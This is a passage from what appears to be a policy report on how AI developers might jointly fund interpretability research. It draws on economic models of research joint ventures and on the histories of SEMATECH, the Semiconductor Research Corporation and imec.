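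The top of the ranking looks more robust than the bottom. In *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D*, Yang (2019) models research that improves the product instead of research that cuts production costs, which makes the model a closer match for interpretability. The coordinated joint venture still gives the highest quality. But the lowest quality comes from fully separate research when spillovers are strong, and from joint budgets without sharing when spillovers are weak. An uncoordinated fund for methods that spill over widely could therefore be better than no fund.

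These comparisons need some care when applied to actual budgets. Hinloopen points out that sharing eliminates duplicated work, so members can spend less and still have more research to use. Developers would also keep their own interpretability teams, whereas most of the models put all research into either the joint venture or the firms. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models both kinds of research together and finds that they reinforce each other. It puts the joint share at between 20% and 80% of the total, rising as spillovers grow. The reinforcement seems plausible for interpretability, because a better general method makes a developer's private work on its own model more productive.

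One large fund isn't necessarily best. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that splitting an industry into exactly two rival ventures, each with shared results and a joint budget, can give customers lower prices than a single venture. Two funds with different research directors would also be less likely to back the same disappointing method, which matters for interpretability because so much of one year's effort went into sparse autoencoders.

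Developers may coordinate so little because agreements are costly to arrange. Leahy and Neary (1997), in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, conclude that cooperation on research is always profitable for the firms, so governments probably don't need to encourage it. However, they assume that firms can reach an agreement at no cost. In the model in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the costs of finding partners and of negotiating and verifying each deal are high enough to make direct cooperation between AI developers unprofitable.

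### Firms that stay outside

Most of the models assume that every firm joins. In the four-firm example, each member of a fund with a joint budget gains a net $400 million. If one firm stays out, the other three choose a budget of $900 million and gain a net $300 million each, while the outsider gains $600 million without paying anything. A second firm would then do better by leaving, because the remaining two would still fund $400 million of research and the firm that left would gain $400 million from it. Neither of the last two would leave, because all four firms would then fund research separately and none could gain more than a net $200 million, which the two members already have. In this example, a voluntary fund that publishes everything therefore ends up with two members and a quarter of the best budget.

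Sharing the results only with members solves this problem. An outsider would then have to pay for its own research, for a net gain of at most $100 million, so all four firms would join. But this turns a public good into a club good, and academics, smaller developers and government testers would lose access to the results.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers legally requiring AI developers to carry insurance, perhaps from a mutual insurer they own together. Such an insurer could pay for safety research to reduce its members' claims, so the requirement would in effect force developers into a joint research venture. Compulsory membership would keep the results public. Governments would first have to pass the law, and the insurer would favour research that reduces the losses it covers.

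### Public money and harm to the public

The basic models also leave out subsidies, though public money often supports research consortia. Flamm and Wang note that matching funds can raise the effective spillover above 1, because each dollar a member contributes can then give its rivals more than a dollar's worth of research. In the two-firm model, a dollar-for-dollar match raises the multiplier of an uncoordinated joint venture from 1 to 2. A generous enough match can therefore make up for weak coordination, which may help if developers can agree to share results but can't agree on how much each will spend.

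Even firms that have solved their own free-rider problem have a reason to spend too little, because accidents also harm people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. Suppose the public gains as much from the interpretability budget as the four firms combined. The best budget is then (8*v*)² = $6,400 million, but firms that count only their own gains still stop at $1,600 million. A dollar-for-dollar public match would bring the budget to $6,400 million.

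Part of the gain also goes to companies that build on the models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a supply chain in which one firm provides a language model and several competing firms sell products based on it. The provider may underinvest in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefit it creates, while competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The product firms could usefully contribute to an interpretability fund, since they want safer models and can't inspect the weights themselves.

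A serious accident could damage every developer, for example by provoking a ban. A developer may therefore gain from better interpretability at a rival even if it loses some customers to that rival as a result, which strengthens the case for joint funding. The spillover model omits this benefit, so its threshold of one half is probably too strict for research that mainly prevents shared disasters.

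### Rivalry over who is first

The models also leave out any race, since their firms do research once and then compete, and none gains by finishing early. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), earlier work has shown that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, and that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Hinloopen notes that if only the first successful innovator will profit, firms that decide together may agree to do less research. Many people would welcome that outcome for scaling, but for an interpretability method that also makes AI models more capable, it would mean less of the research the fund was meant to support.

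Askell and colleagues caution that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The weaker the advantage, the closer the situation is to the simpler models. A developer that has fallen behind may still be an unreliable member. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development more often. If companies behave similarly, the fund should expect trouble collecting dues from whichever member is behind.

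Shared research could also affect the race itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, the leader has enough to lose that it waits for the threshold to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

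Faster safety progress makes waiting easier to sustain because the leader gives up less time. A successful interpretability fund might therefore help, although the rate of safety progress is a fixed input to the model. But when risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances at nearly AI's maximum speed. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Better tools from a fund would not reduce that problem unless members used them to show each other what their unreleased models could do.

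More safety research could also make developers feel able to release a model sooner. The matchmaker paper finds that cooperation which speeds up development increases the total expected damage unless the firms pay a fee that reflects that damage. An interpretability fund would lower the risk if its members used the results to find faults and delay release, but some of the benefit would disappear if they used them mainly to get products through safety checks sooner.

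## SEMATECH, the chipmakers' manufacturing consortium

SEMATECH is the most prominent case of rival firms jointly funding research. Fourteen US chipmakers formed it in 1987 as a research consortium, an organisation through which several firms fund research under agreed rules on dues, control and results. It doesn't match any of the simple models, because the members financed a common programme and shared its results but also kept their own laboratories, and the US government paid almost half of the cost. Economists have tried to measure how membership changed the firms' total research spending, and their results give reason to doubt that a joint fund simply adds to what its members already spend.

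### A shared weakness in manufacturing

By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms were making chips better and more cheaply than American ones. Japan overtook the United States as the leading chip producer in 1985, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that American plants got 80% to 90% of their wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98%. With the same equipment, Japanese plants could also process two to three times as many wafers in a given time, he said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003).

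American firms were strong in chip design and did most of their research there. Webre (1987), in the Congressional Budget Office study *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, reports that chipmakers spent about $2 billion a year on research but only $200 million to $300 million of it on manufacturing. Competitors could easily copy an improvement in manufacturing, so a firm had more to gain from a proprietary design. Equipment suppliers spent another $500 million, but many of them were small and could not afford much research. Competitors can also easily copy a published interpretability method, which is a drawback for the developer that paid for it.

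The industry had tried to cooperate before, in Operation Leapfrog, a response to Japan's first big market gains. That effort collapsed when chip sales boomed in 1983 and 1984, and Webre asked whether SEMATECH would also last only as long as times were bad. This time the government joined in. The Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips for its weapons, and in December 1987 Congress authorised it to contribute $100 million a year for five years, matched by the members. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore's panel, thought the consortium would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made most firms feel they could not risk being left out.

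### Dues, votes and lent staff

Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Flamm and Wang give the maximum as 15% of the members' combined contributions, which is the same amount when those contributions total $100 million. The maximum was meant to stop one large firm from dominating, and each member had a single vote on the board. But the minimum and maximum made dues regressive. A chipmaker with $50 million in sales would have paid 2%, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%.

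Member firms contributed people as well as money. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about 220 of the 400 technical staff were employees of member firms, who worked at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months before returning to their employers. Several executives said that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through such personal contact. Lending staff suits research that is hard to write down in full, as a good deal of interpretability research probably is.

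SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it placed no limits on what members spent on research elsewhere. A member had to give two years' notice before leaving, so one firm's withdrawal could not immediately cut the budget. Only US-owned firms could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away Japanese-owned applicants, including Hitachi's US subsidiary.

The government had much less control than its share of the cost might suggest. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, attended board meetings but was not a member, and Congress limited the department's power to change the research programme. GAO supported this arrangement because the companies knew their own manufacturing weaknesses best and had a stake in the result, having paid at least half of the cost.

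### Rules against free riding

The founders expected other firms to wait to see whether the research succeeded, then use it without paying. The founders adopted several rules to make membership worth more than waiting, but dropped or weakened most of them within a few years.

| Device | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment holdback | For one year, suppliers could sell equipment developed with SEMATECH's help only to members | SEMATECH ended it in 1991 |
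| Exclusive licence | Only members could use SEMATECH's knowledge for two years; other US firms could then license it for a nominal royalty | SEMATECH had dropped it by 1995 |
| Right of first acceptance | Members could order and receive new equipment first, about six to nine months before others | It replaced the holdback and was still in force in the mid-1990s |
| Back dues | A late joiner had to pay dues for every year since the founding | The board agreed in principle to drop it after 1992 |

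The holdback conflicted with one of SEMATECH's aims. The consortium wanted American equipment suppliers to catch up with their Japanese rivals, but a supplier that can't sell a new machine to most of the world's chipmakers for a year has trouble recovering its development costs. The new rule let suppliers sell to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors, once a machine was ready for the market. Rockwell, a member, told the auditors that American chipmakers needed strong domestic suppliers to match Japan, but that those suppliers' sales to Japan reduced any advantage the chipmakers would gain. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that non-members would benefit as much as members unless SEMATECH gave members something specific for their dues.

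In practice, outsiders seem to have gained little at first. GAO interviewed executives of ten non-member chipmakers in 1991 and 1992, when much of the new equipment was only beginning to reach the market. Most said their companies had received at most slight benefits, but half of the executives thought SEMATECH was improving the US industry's competitive position to at least a moderate extent. A later study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found some evidence that non-members' share prices rose when SEMATECH announced technical progress. These announcements also had a strong positive effect on members that built computers and other systems as well as chips, but little effect on members that mainly made chips.

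Most of the ten non-members told GAO they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the $1 million minimum. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms also said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. SEMATECH defended the minimum as a way to keep small and large members equal, since each had one vote and the same access to the technology. GAO suggested an associate membership that would open parts of the programme to smaller firms. Four of the executives said that information about the research, or access to seminars, workshops and technical papers, would help them most. Providing this would presumably have cost the consortium very little.

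The back-dues rule discouraged waiting, but it probably made things worse for small firms because joining became more expensive every year. By 1992 a small firm would have owed around $5 million at the minimum rate. The board had not yet formally repealed the rule because no serious applicant had come forward. Moore counted the lack of new US members among SEMATECH's disappointments, since the number of American chip companies had grown rapidly and essentially none of the new ones had joined.

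### From a shared factory to grants for suppliers

SEMATECH's founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside the consortium, building and running a factory to test manufacturing methods. DARPA had doubts about the plan and, before releasing money in May 1988, obtained a promise that at least 20% would go to outside research. The factory was supposed to have two production lines, using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Members also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running the factory at full volume.

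In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. If these suppliers failed, every chipmaker would have to rely on foreign machines, so SEMATECH made strengthening the suppliers a priority. Projects with equipment makers received less than $30 million in 1989 but about $130 million of a $233 million budget by 1991, according to trade press figures cited by Irwin and Klenow. The largest effort concerned lithography machines, which transfer circuit patterns onto chips. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) reports that this effort cost $145 million over five years and mainly involved two suppliers.

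The change left SEMATECH with an expensive factory that it no longer fully needed. It had spent $177 million on construction and renovation in 1988 and 1989, but by 1992 it was using only about 60% of the factory's capacity. By the end of 1991 it also had surplus equipment that had cost $55.2 million and had a book value of $19.2 million, though some of the surplus came from an upgrade to larger wafers and from tests in members' own plants. The auditors concluded that a thorough study of the suppliers at the start would have let SEMATECH help them sooner, and that a cheaper factory might have been enough. SEMATECH's officials replied that a consortium must also be able to respond to changing circumstances.

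Some members had joined for the original programme. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they would withdraw, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from developing advanced manufacturing processes towards giving cash to equipment companies. LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had been more interested in raising yields (the percentage of chips that work) and cutting costs through better methods. In *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) also found that the original goal of developing next-generation manufacturing technology was hard to achieve. An interpretability fund could easily lose members in the same way, given how quickly Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams changed their priorities.

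Most of the firms that stayed were fairly satisfied. Six told the auditors they were breaking even or doing better, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said 1991 was the first year they had at least broken even. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for about $17 million a year. These are the companies' own estimates, and they had a reason to be positive because they were asking Congress for more public money at the time.

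### Irwin and Klenow's estimate

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it got firms to spend more on research whose benefits spill over widely, which each would have underfunded alone. Members' total research spending should then rise, by at most the 1% of sales they paid in dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it let members stop duplicating one another's work, so their total spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow argued that a government subsidy makes sense under the first hypothesis, but that under the second, firms already have enough private reason to cooperate.

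In their model, each member's effective research is

*E* = *I* + (1 + λ)θ*S*.

Here *I* is the firm's own research spending and *S* is the total that all members pay into the consortium. The rate of public matching, λ, is 1 if the government matches dues dollar for dollar. The last term, θ, measures how useful a dollar of consortium research is to the firm compared with a dollar of its own research.

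Suppose the 14 members are the same size and each pays 1% of sales. The consortium then spends an amount equal to 28% of one member's sales, half of it public money. If its research is a perfect substitute for a member's own, each member can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and have as much effective research as before. Counting its dues, the member's total research spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales, so it spends less whenever θ is above 1/28, or about 0.036. Because 14 firms use the results and the government pays half, the consortium's research can save each firm money even if it is far less useful to the firm than its own.

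They compared research spending as a percentage of sales at member and non-member firms. Their sample covered 71 firms over various parts of 1970 to 1993, for a total of 689 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). It included only companies whose main business was semiconductors, which left out eight of the 14 founding members, including IBM, AT&T and Motorola. The six founding members in the sample were Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments.

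Before 1988, SEMATECH members spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research, while non-members spent 7.4%. Afterwards, the averages were 11.4% and 11.3%. The gap narrowed partly because new firms that did a lot of research had entered the industry, so Irwin and Klenow controlled for lasting differences between firms, conditions in each year, each firm's age and its research spending the year before. They found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales.

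In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. If membership lowered their research spending by 1.4 percentage points of sales, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without it, or $300 million more. This saving is larger than SEMATECH's whole budget, though the sample includes fewer than half of the founding members.

For the model to explain such a fall, 28θ − 1 would have to equal 1.4, which gives θ ≈ 0.086. A dollar of SEMATECH research would then have replaced about 8.6 cents of research at each of the 14 firms, or $1.20 in total. Because the government paid half, each dollar of dues would have saved members $2.40 on their own research. SEMATECH could plausibly have eliminated that much duplication.

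The other evidence fits the sharing hypothesis less well. Members' profits as a share of sales rose by 5 to 7 points relative to non-members', but if the only gain had been a research saving of 1.4% of sales, they should have risen by about 1.4 points, so something else was presumably helping these firms. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

### Flamm and Wang's re-estimate

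Flamm and Wang first objected to inferring firms' motives from their spending. If spillovers are below the threshold described earlier, firms that commit to a joint budget can also do less research, so a fall in spending doesn't rule out the commitment hypothesis. Sharing can also increase spending. They describe two companies that must each complete three preliminary projects before starting a profitable project of their own. If neither can afford all the preliminary work alone, neither begins. If they split the cost, both may find their own projects worth doing, and total research then rises even though neither uses the other's private results.

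Savings on research could also attract new companies into the industry, and their spending would partly replace what the existing members had cut. A subsidy may also be justified even without spillovers, because an inventor who can keep an invention entirely private may still be unable to charge each user what it is worth to them, and so may do less research than would be best for society.

They also found problems in the data. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the published results using the original data and code. The published table had swapped the columns for research relative to sales and research relative to assets. They also say that one of the main estimates, a fall of 1.04 points, should have been 0.01. That correction may itself be a mistake, because 1.04 percentage points written as a fraction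 is 0.0104, and the standard error beside the corrected figure is still 0.56. Their recalculation confirmed the other main estimate, a fall of 1.53 points when firms with more assets count for more.

Flamm and Wang then re-estimated the effect using comparable chip companies. When they gave larger firms more weight, they found that among integrated-circuit manufacturers in the original data, membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.5 percentage points in the first year. The effect grew to about 2.3 points in the long run because each year's spending depends partly on the previous year's. When they weighted every firm equally, the first-year fall was only 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few firms.

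Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the period to 1998, hoping that more data would settle the matter, but it didn't. The estimates that gave more weight to larger firms showed a fall of between 2.3 and 3.7 points. Those that counted every firm equally ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, with very large margins of error. Because SEMATECH's activities had changed so much, Flamm and Wang also allowed its effect to differ between four periods. When they used a method meant to correct a known bias in this kind of model, they could not distinguish the effect from zero in any period. Equipment suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH did not clearly change their research spending.

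They concluded that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but doubted that the model captures what happened. The result is sensitive enough that Flamm told the National Research Council symposium the effect was approximately zero, although the paper in the same volume reports a fall.

The firms' own statements support the view that SEMATECH replaced some of their other research. Of the five members that answered a survey by Irwin and Klenow, three said their dues came out of an unchanged research budget, and two said SEMATECH had let them spend less in total. In 1992, when the government was considering a smaller contribution, 10 of the 12 remaining members told GAO they would not make up the difference. AT&T said paying more would take money from its own research projects, and Texas Instruments said it would have to cut areas such as new product development.

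A large increase in members' total research spending therefore looks unlikely, and a modest fall is quite possible. Members might have had as much useful research as before, or more, for less money, so a fall in spending would not mean that SEMATECH failed. These estimates also don't refute Webre's forecast that the originally planned budget of $250 million would raise US spending on chip-manufacturing research by about a third, because nobody measured manufacturing research separately, and members may have paid for more of it by spending less on chip design.

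AI developers might use a joint fund as a reason to shrink their own interpretability teams. That would be efficient if the teams had been duplicating one another's work, but it would do little to narrow the gap between spending on interpretability and spending on scaling. SEMATECH had no rule against such cuts because its members promised only to pay their dues. To increase total spending on interpretability, a joint fund would need its members to commit to maintaining their own spending, or would have to concentrate on research that none of them would otherwise do.

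### After the subsidy

In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its regular federal grant. GAO's *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* (1995) notes that SEMATECH did not intend to seek certain government funding after December 1996, and Flamm and Wang date the end of the subsidy to fiscal 1996. The government had spent about $850 million by then. The members kept paying, and contributed more than they had when the government matched their dues. Flamm and Wang consider this the only sure evidence about SEMATECH's value. A substantial share of the members evidently thought it was worth its full cost to them.

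The consortium also stopped being exclusively American. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign firms on the change to 300-millimetre wafers. Moore called this a perfect example of where SEMATECH could help, because equipment makers could not afford to develop machines for different wafer sizes at the same time, so the whole industry had to move together. Some suppliers complained that SEMATECH had encouraged them to invest before chipmakers were ready to buy. The consortium set up a separate international body in 1998 and merged into it the following year. By the early 2000s, International SEMATECH had eight American and five foreign members, which accounted for a much larger share of world chip sales than the original members had.

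SEMATECH was still operating nearly 20 years after its founding. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* reports a claim by one of the consortium's strategists that members earned a 540% annual return and had received $2 billion in value over five years. These figures are hard to assess because other researchers who tried to calculate members' returns on projects completed by 1993 found that the companies had never consistently tracked their gains.

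American chipmakers regained market share, and supporters often credit SEMATECH. But the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American firms were stronger. Moore argued that SEMATECH was a very good public investment because by then Intel alone paid more tax every quarter than the government had ever spent on the consortium, but this follows only if Intel would have done much worse without it.

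The improvement in yields is also weaker evidence than it looks. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing Japan's lead from 15 percentage points in 1986 to 9 in 1991. But the firm's own figures show a lead of 19 points in 1987 and 11 in 1989, so most of the improvement came before SEMATECH's work with suppliers could have had much effect. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called SEMATECH's record "a warning rather than a blueprint" for federal technology policy.

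SEMATECH's contribution to common standards is easier to trace. At least eight members adopted its model for calculating the full cost of owning a machine, including the cost of defective wafers, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once to satisfy different customers. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems by importance, made the top ten the standard system and cut nine months from the development time. No single customer could easily have done this, because the others would still have wanted their own versions.

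Members also said they gained just from talking to one another. A 1984 law had eased antitrust restrictions on joint research, and SEMATECH gave the firms a regular place to compare their manufacturing problems. They discovered that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets. Interpretability teams may be in a similar position, since researchers working independently have already developed closely related ways of turning activations into text.

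## The Semiconductor Research Corporation and imec

Chipmakers also share research through two organisations that are more than 40 years old, neither of which requires them to run a factory together. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which the US chip industry founded in 1982, funds research at universities. Imec, which Belgium's Flemish government founded in 1984, runs its own laboratory and charges companies to join its programmes.

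### Company money for university research

SRC's members include direct competitors. In an article on SRC's newest programme, LaPedus lists 16 members, including Intel, AMD, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and TSMC. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell (2022) place the research that members fund between "blue sky" basic science and early product development. Results at that stage are years away from any product, so members lose little by sharing them with rivals.

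The members first agree on what the industry will need. SRC and the industry's trade association wrote a plan for the technology required by 2030, and SRC then led work on a more detailed roadmap for chips and their packaging. SRC's *Semiconductor Research Corporation announces 2023 Call for Research, $16.5M in Funding Opportunities* ties three-year university projects to the plan. According to MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* (2023), SRC issues calls several times a year, usually asks for short white papers, and reviews these before requesting full proposals. Funded researchers report every quarter, write a yearly summary and present their work at annual reviews.

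The sums are small for companies of this size. SRC expected its $16.5 million call in 2023 to support 50 to 100 graduate students. In 2026 it launched SPARC, a programme on chips and packaging, with 21 projects and more than $13 million in funding. Purdue University's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026) announces one of the awards, which covers five projects over three years, or $270,000 per project per year. If the 16 companies on LaPedus's list paid for all of SPARC in equal shares over three years, each would pay about $270,000 a year. That share is less than half the lowest cost assumed above for one interpretability researcher at a frontier developer, although members also pay for SRC's other programmes.

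### Licences, recruits and complaints

SRC automatically receives an irrevocable, royalty-free, worldwide licence to any invention or software it pays for, and it can pass this licence on to its members and to their customers and suppliers. The licence is non-exclusive, so no member can use it to shut out another. Members also don't have to decide early which inventions to license. MIT's *Technology translation, startups and intellectual property* points out that companies struggle with this decision because an invention in chip hardware typically takes 10 years to reach the market and often shows no clear commercial value at first.

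The research doesn't stay secret for long. A university must show SRC every paper, poster or set of slides at least 60 days before releasing it, and must wait up to another 30 days if someone needs to remove confidential information or file a patent. Non-members can then read the paper, but they don't get SRC's licence to any invention it describes. Members also learn about promising directions and dead ends by talking to the researchers, who don't publish everything they know.

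Members also gain trained recruits. An undated profile of SRC on GrantForward, a database of research funders, lists more than 1,200 sponsored students and more than 100 partner universities. Members still compete to hire these students, though they can all read the same papers. Shivakumar and colleagues credit SRC with helping thousands of students into the industry, though some would presumably have gone there anyway. Interpretability has only a few hundred experienced researchers, so the students a joint fund trains could prove as valuable as its results.

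Universities have to give up some control in return. MIT wrote its guidance to warn faculty about contract terms that SRC had recently adopted, mainly those on background IP, which is the intellectual property that a participant brings to a joint project. Foreground IP is what the project creates. Before the contract starts, researchers must list any earlier inventions and software that the project will use or that someone would need to use its results. If they leave something out, SRC and its members get a free licence to it. If the project later needs something that the university developed with other money, members get a licence to it for a flat $10,000. Investors in start-ups generally insist on exclusive rights, so these licences make it harder to build a company on the earlier work.

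MIT also calls the reporting terms "burdensome" and strongly encourages its faculty to propose only projects that need none of their background IP. If many researchers do this, SRC's members will receive fewer proposals that build on the best existing work, as a result of their broad licence. An interpretability fund with similar terms could put off researchers who hope to start a company, since venture capital is already available in the field.

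### Federal partners

Government money lets SRC support much larger projects. DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* describes a 25-year partnership between the agency, SRC and industry. NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology laboratories, reports $230 million in JUMP 2.0 grants to seven research centres, an average of almost $33 million each.

Federal support can also end quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded SRC $285 million for SMART USA, an institute to develop digital twins (virtual models) of chips and the machines that make them. Manufacturing USA's *Biden Harris Administration Awards Semiconductor Research Corporation Manufacturing Consortium* puts the planned investment from all sources at more than $1 billion. The department cancelled the award later that year. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, objected that SRC had won it in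 a "methodical, fair, and competitive" process. According to Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled*, an institute spokesperson said the government had confirmed that SMART USA was meeting all its performance targets.

SRC still had its members, and it launched SPARC the following year. But the cancelled award was about 22 times the size of SPARC, so companies had not replaced the lost money through that programme. A joint fund for interpretability that relied on matching funds would run the same risk, and could limit the damage by keeping its core programme small enough to fund from dues.

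SRC's design also depends on university researchers being able to do useful work with the equipment available to them. Academics can test a new material or device in a university laboratory without owning a production line. Open models likewise let academics do useful interpretability research, so a fund like SRC could support work on methods, software tools and benchmarks. Its grants would have to be larger than SRC's, though, or include computing time. At the rental prices used earlier, $270,000 would rent only 10 to 20 AI chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries.

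### A laboratory without a chipmaker behind it

Some research needs equipment that no university can afford and that even a large chipmaker would rather not buy alone. Shivakumar's *Imec* (2024) reports that the laboratory has invested more than $5 billion in its pilot line, a small-scale production line for testing new manufacturing processes. According to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026), imec has more than 6,500 experts, and its partners include TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Their engineers work side by side in imec's cleanrooms.

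Companies trust imec partly because it doesn't compete in their markets and Belgium has no large chipmaker for it to favour. In 2008 it declined to join research projects under the European Eureka initiative because it thought they often supported "national champions", though it later took part in a few. Its neutrality has limits, since the major Chinese firms are absent from its programmes.

Unlike SEMATECH's members, imec's customers do not run the organisation. Four of its nine directors come from Flemish universities, two come from Flemish industry, and government ministries choose the other three. Researchers from the most closely involved companies, which imec calls core partners, join professors in reviewing every project twice a year. Customers can also influence the research by choosing which programmes to pay for. When LSI Logic, Micron and Harris disliked SEMATECH's new priorities,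 they had to leave the consortium altogether, whereas at imec they could have dropped a single programme.

Only imec bears the risk of preparing a programme that nobody joins. Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2013), in *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems*, argue that this arrangement is still faster than a consortium, where members must first reach a consensus. Their study is the most detailed account of imec's rules, but two of its five authors worked at imec and the interviews were with imec's managers, so it is weaker evidence of what customers think.

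### Four classes of results

Imec's shared programmes cover research that is three to eight years ahead of the market. Each company signs its own contract with imec and pays an entrance fee and then a yearly fee. In return, the company can use imec's relevant background IP, which comes from university research and earlier programmes, and some of the foreground IP. Imec sorts the foreground IP into four classes.

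| Class | Who does the research | Who owns the result | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Imec's staff alone | Imec | Partners, under licence |
| R1 | Imec and one or more partners | Imec and those partners | Other partners, under licence |
| R1* | As for R1, but a partner wants to keep the result from certain others | As for R1 | Only some partners, often not the firm's competitors |
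| R2 | Imec, for one partner that pays the full cost | That partner | Nobody, including imec |

The licences are non-exclusive, and a company cannot transfer its licence outside the programme without permission. Each licence also covers only what the company needs, so a firm that designs chips but has no factory gets the design results and little of the manufacturing research.

A programme on insulating materials for chips shows why imec needs the R1* class. Several competing equipment makers took part, each with a different material. All partners learned how such materials work in general, but no equipment maker saw the performance data on a competitor's material. An interpretability laboratory could adopt the same rule by sharing new methods with every member but giving findings about a private model only to that model's developer.

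Joint ownership of R1 results causes some problems. Imec prefers to own a patent alone and give the partner a licence that the partner can pass on, because this gives imec more control and less paperwork. It also wants to avoid suing its own customers. Its contracts therefore require a co-owner to seek an agreement with a suspected infringer before going to court. If the case goes ahead, imec mostly stays out of it and takes no share of the costs or proceeds.

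Imec earns only 1% to 2% of its revenue from selling or licensing technology directly. It mainly uses its rights to start new programmes, since the results of one programme become background IP for the next. This gives companies that want to use those results a reason to keep paying.

### Joining in the fourth year

In 2005, imec began experimenting with three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits on top of one another. It opened a shared programme in 2008 after signing contracts with the first key partners. By 2013 the programme had grown to 34 companies. Partners' own employees made up 24% of the research team, and public money covered 2% of the cost.

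A chipmaker joining at the start of 2011, for example, would negotiate with imec and wouldn't have to bargain with existing members. After paying the entrance fee and its first yearly fee, it would get a licence to the relevant background IP, including imec's early experiments, and to any earlier programme results its contract covered. If imec's staff had already found a better way to thin wafers (R0), a rival and imec had invented a way to bond them (R1), and a toolmaker had tested a new machine (R1*), the newcomer could use the thinning and bonding methods in its own factories. It couldn't see the toolmaker's restricted data and, unlike the rival, it couldn't license the bonding method to other companies.

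The newcomer then sends an engineer to Leuven, where imec has its main laboratory. If the engineer and an imec researcher invent a new test for stacked chips, the newcomer becomes a co-owner and the other partners can get licences. The newcomer can also pay imec to adapt the programme's method of connecting stacked chips to its own wafers. This work counts as R2 research, so the newcomer alone owns the result. Some partners in the real programme asked for this kind of adaptation.

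Waiting would have saved the newcomer some money. If the entrance fee and the yearly fee were each €1 million, a founding partner would have paid €6 million by the end of 2012 and the newcomer €3 million. SEMATECH's back-dues rule would also have charged the newcomer for the three missed years. Without such a rule, a company that waits mainly loses three years of access to the programme's results and any share in the ownership of early inventions. That loss would be serious in interpretability, where methods can go out of favour within a year or two, so a joint laboratory might not need back dues to discourage waiting.

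### Public money and returns

Imec's revenue grew from €6.5 million in 1984 to €300 million in 2011 and €941 million in 2023. Public grants provided more than 90% of its operating revenue at the start and 15% in 2011. In 2023 industry provided 75%, or about €706 million, while Flanders paid 16%, the European Union 6% and other government programmes 3%.

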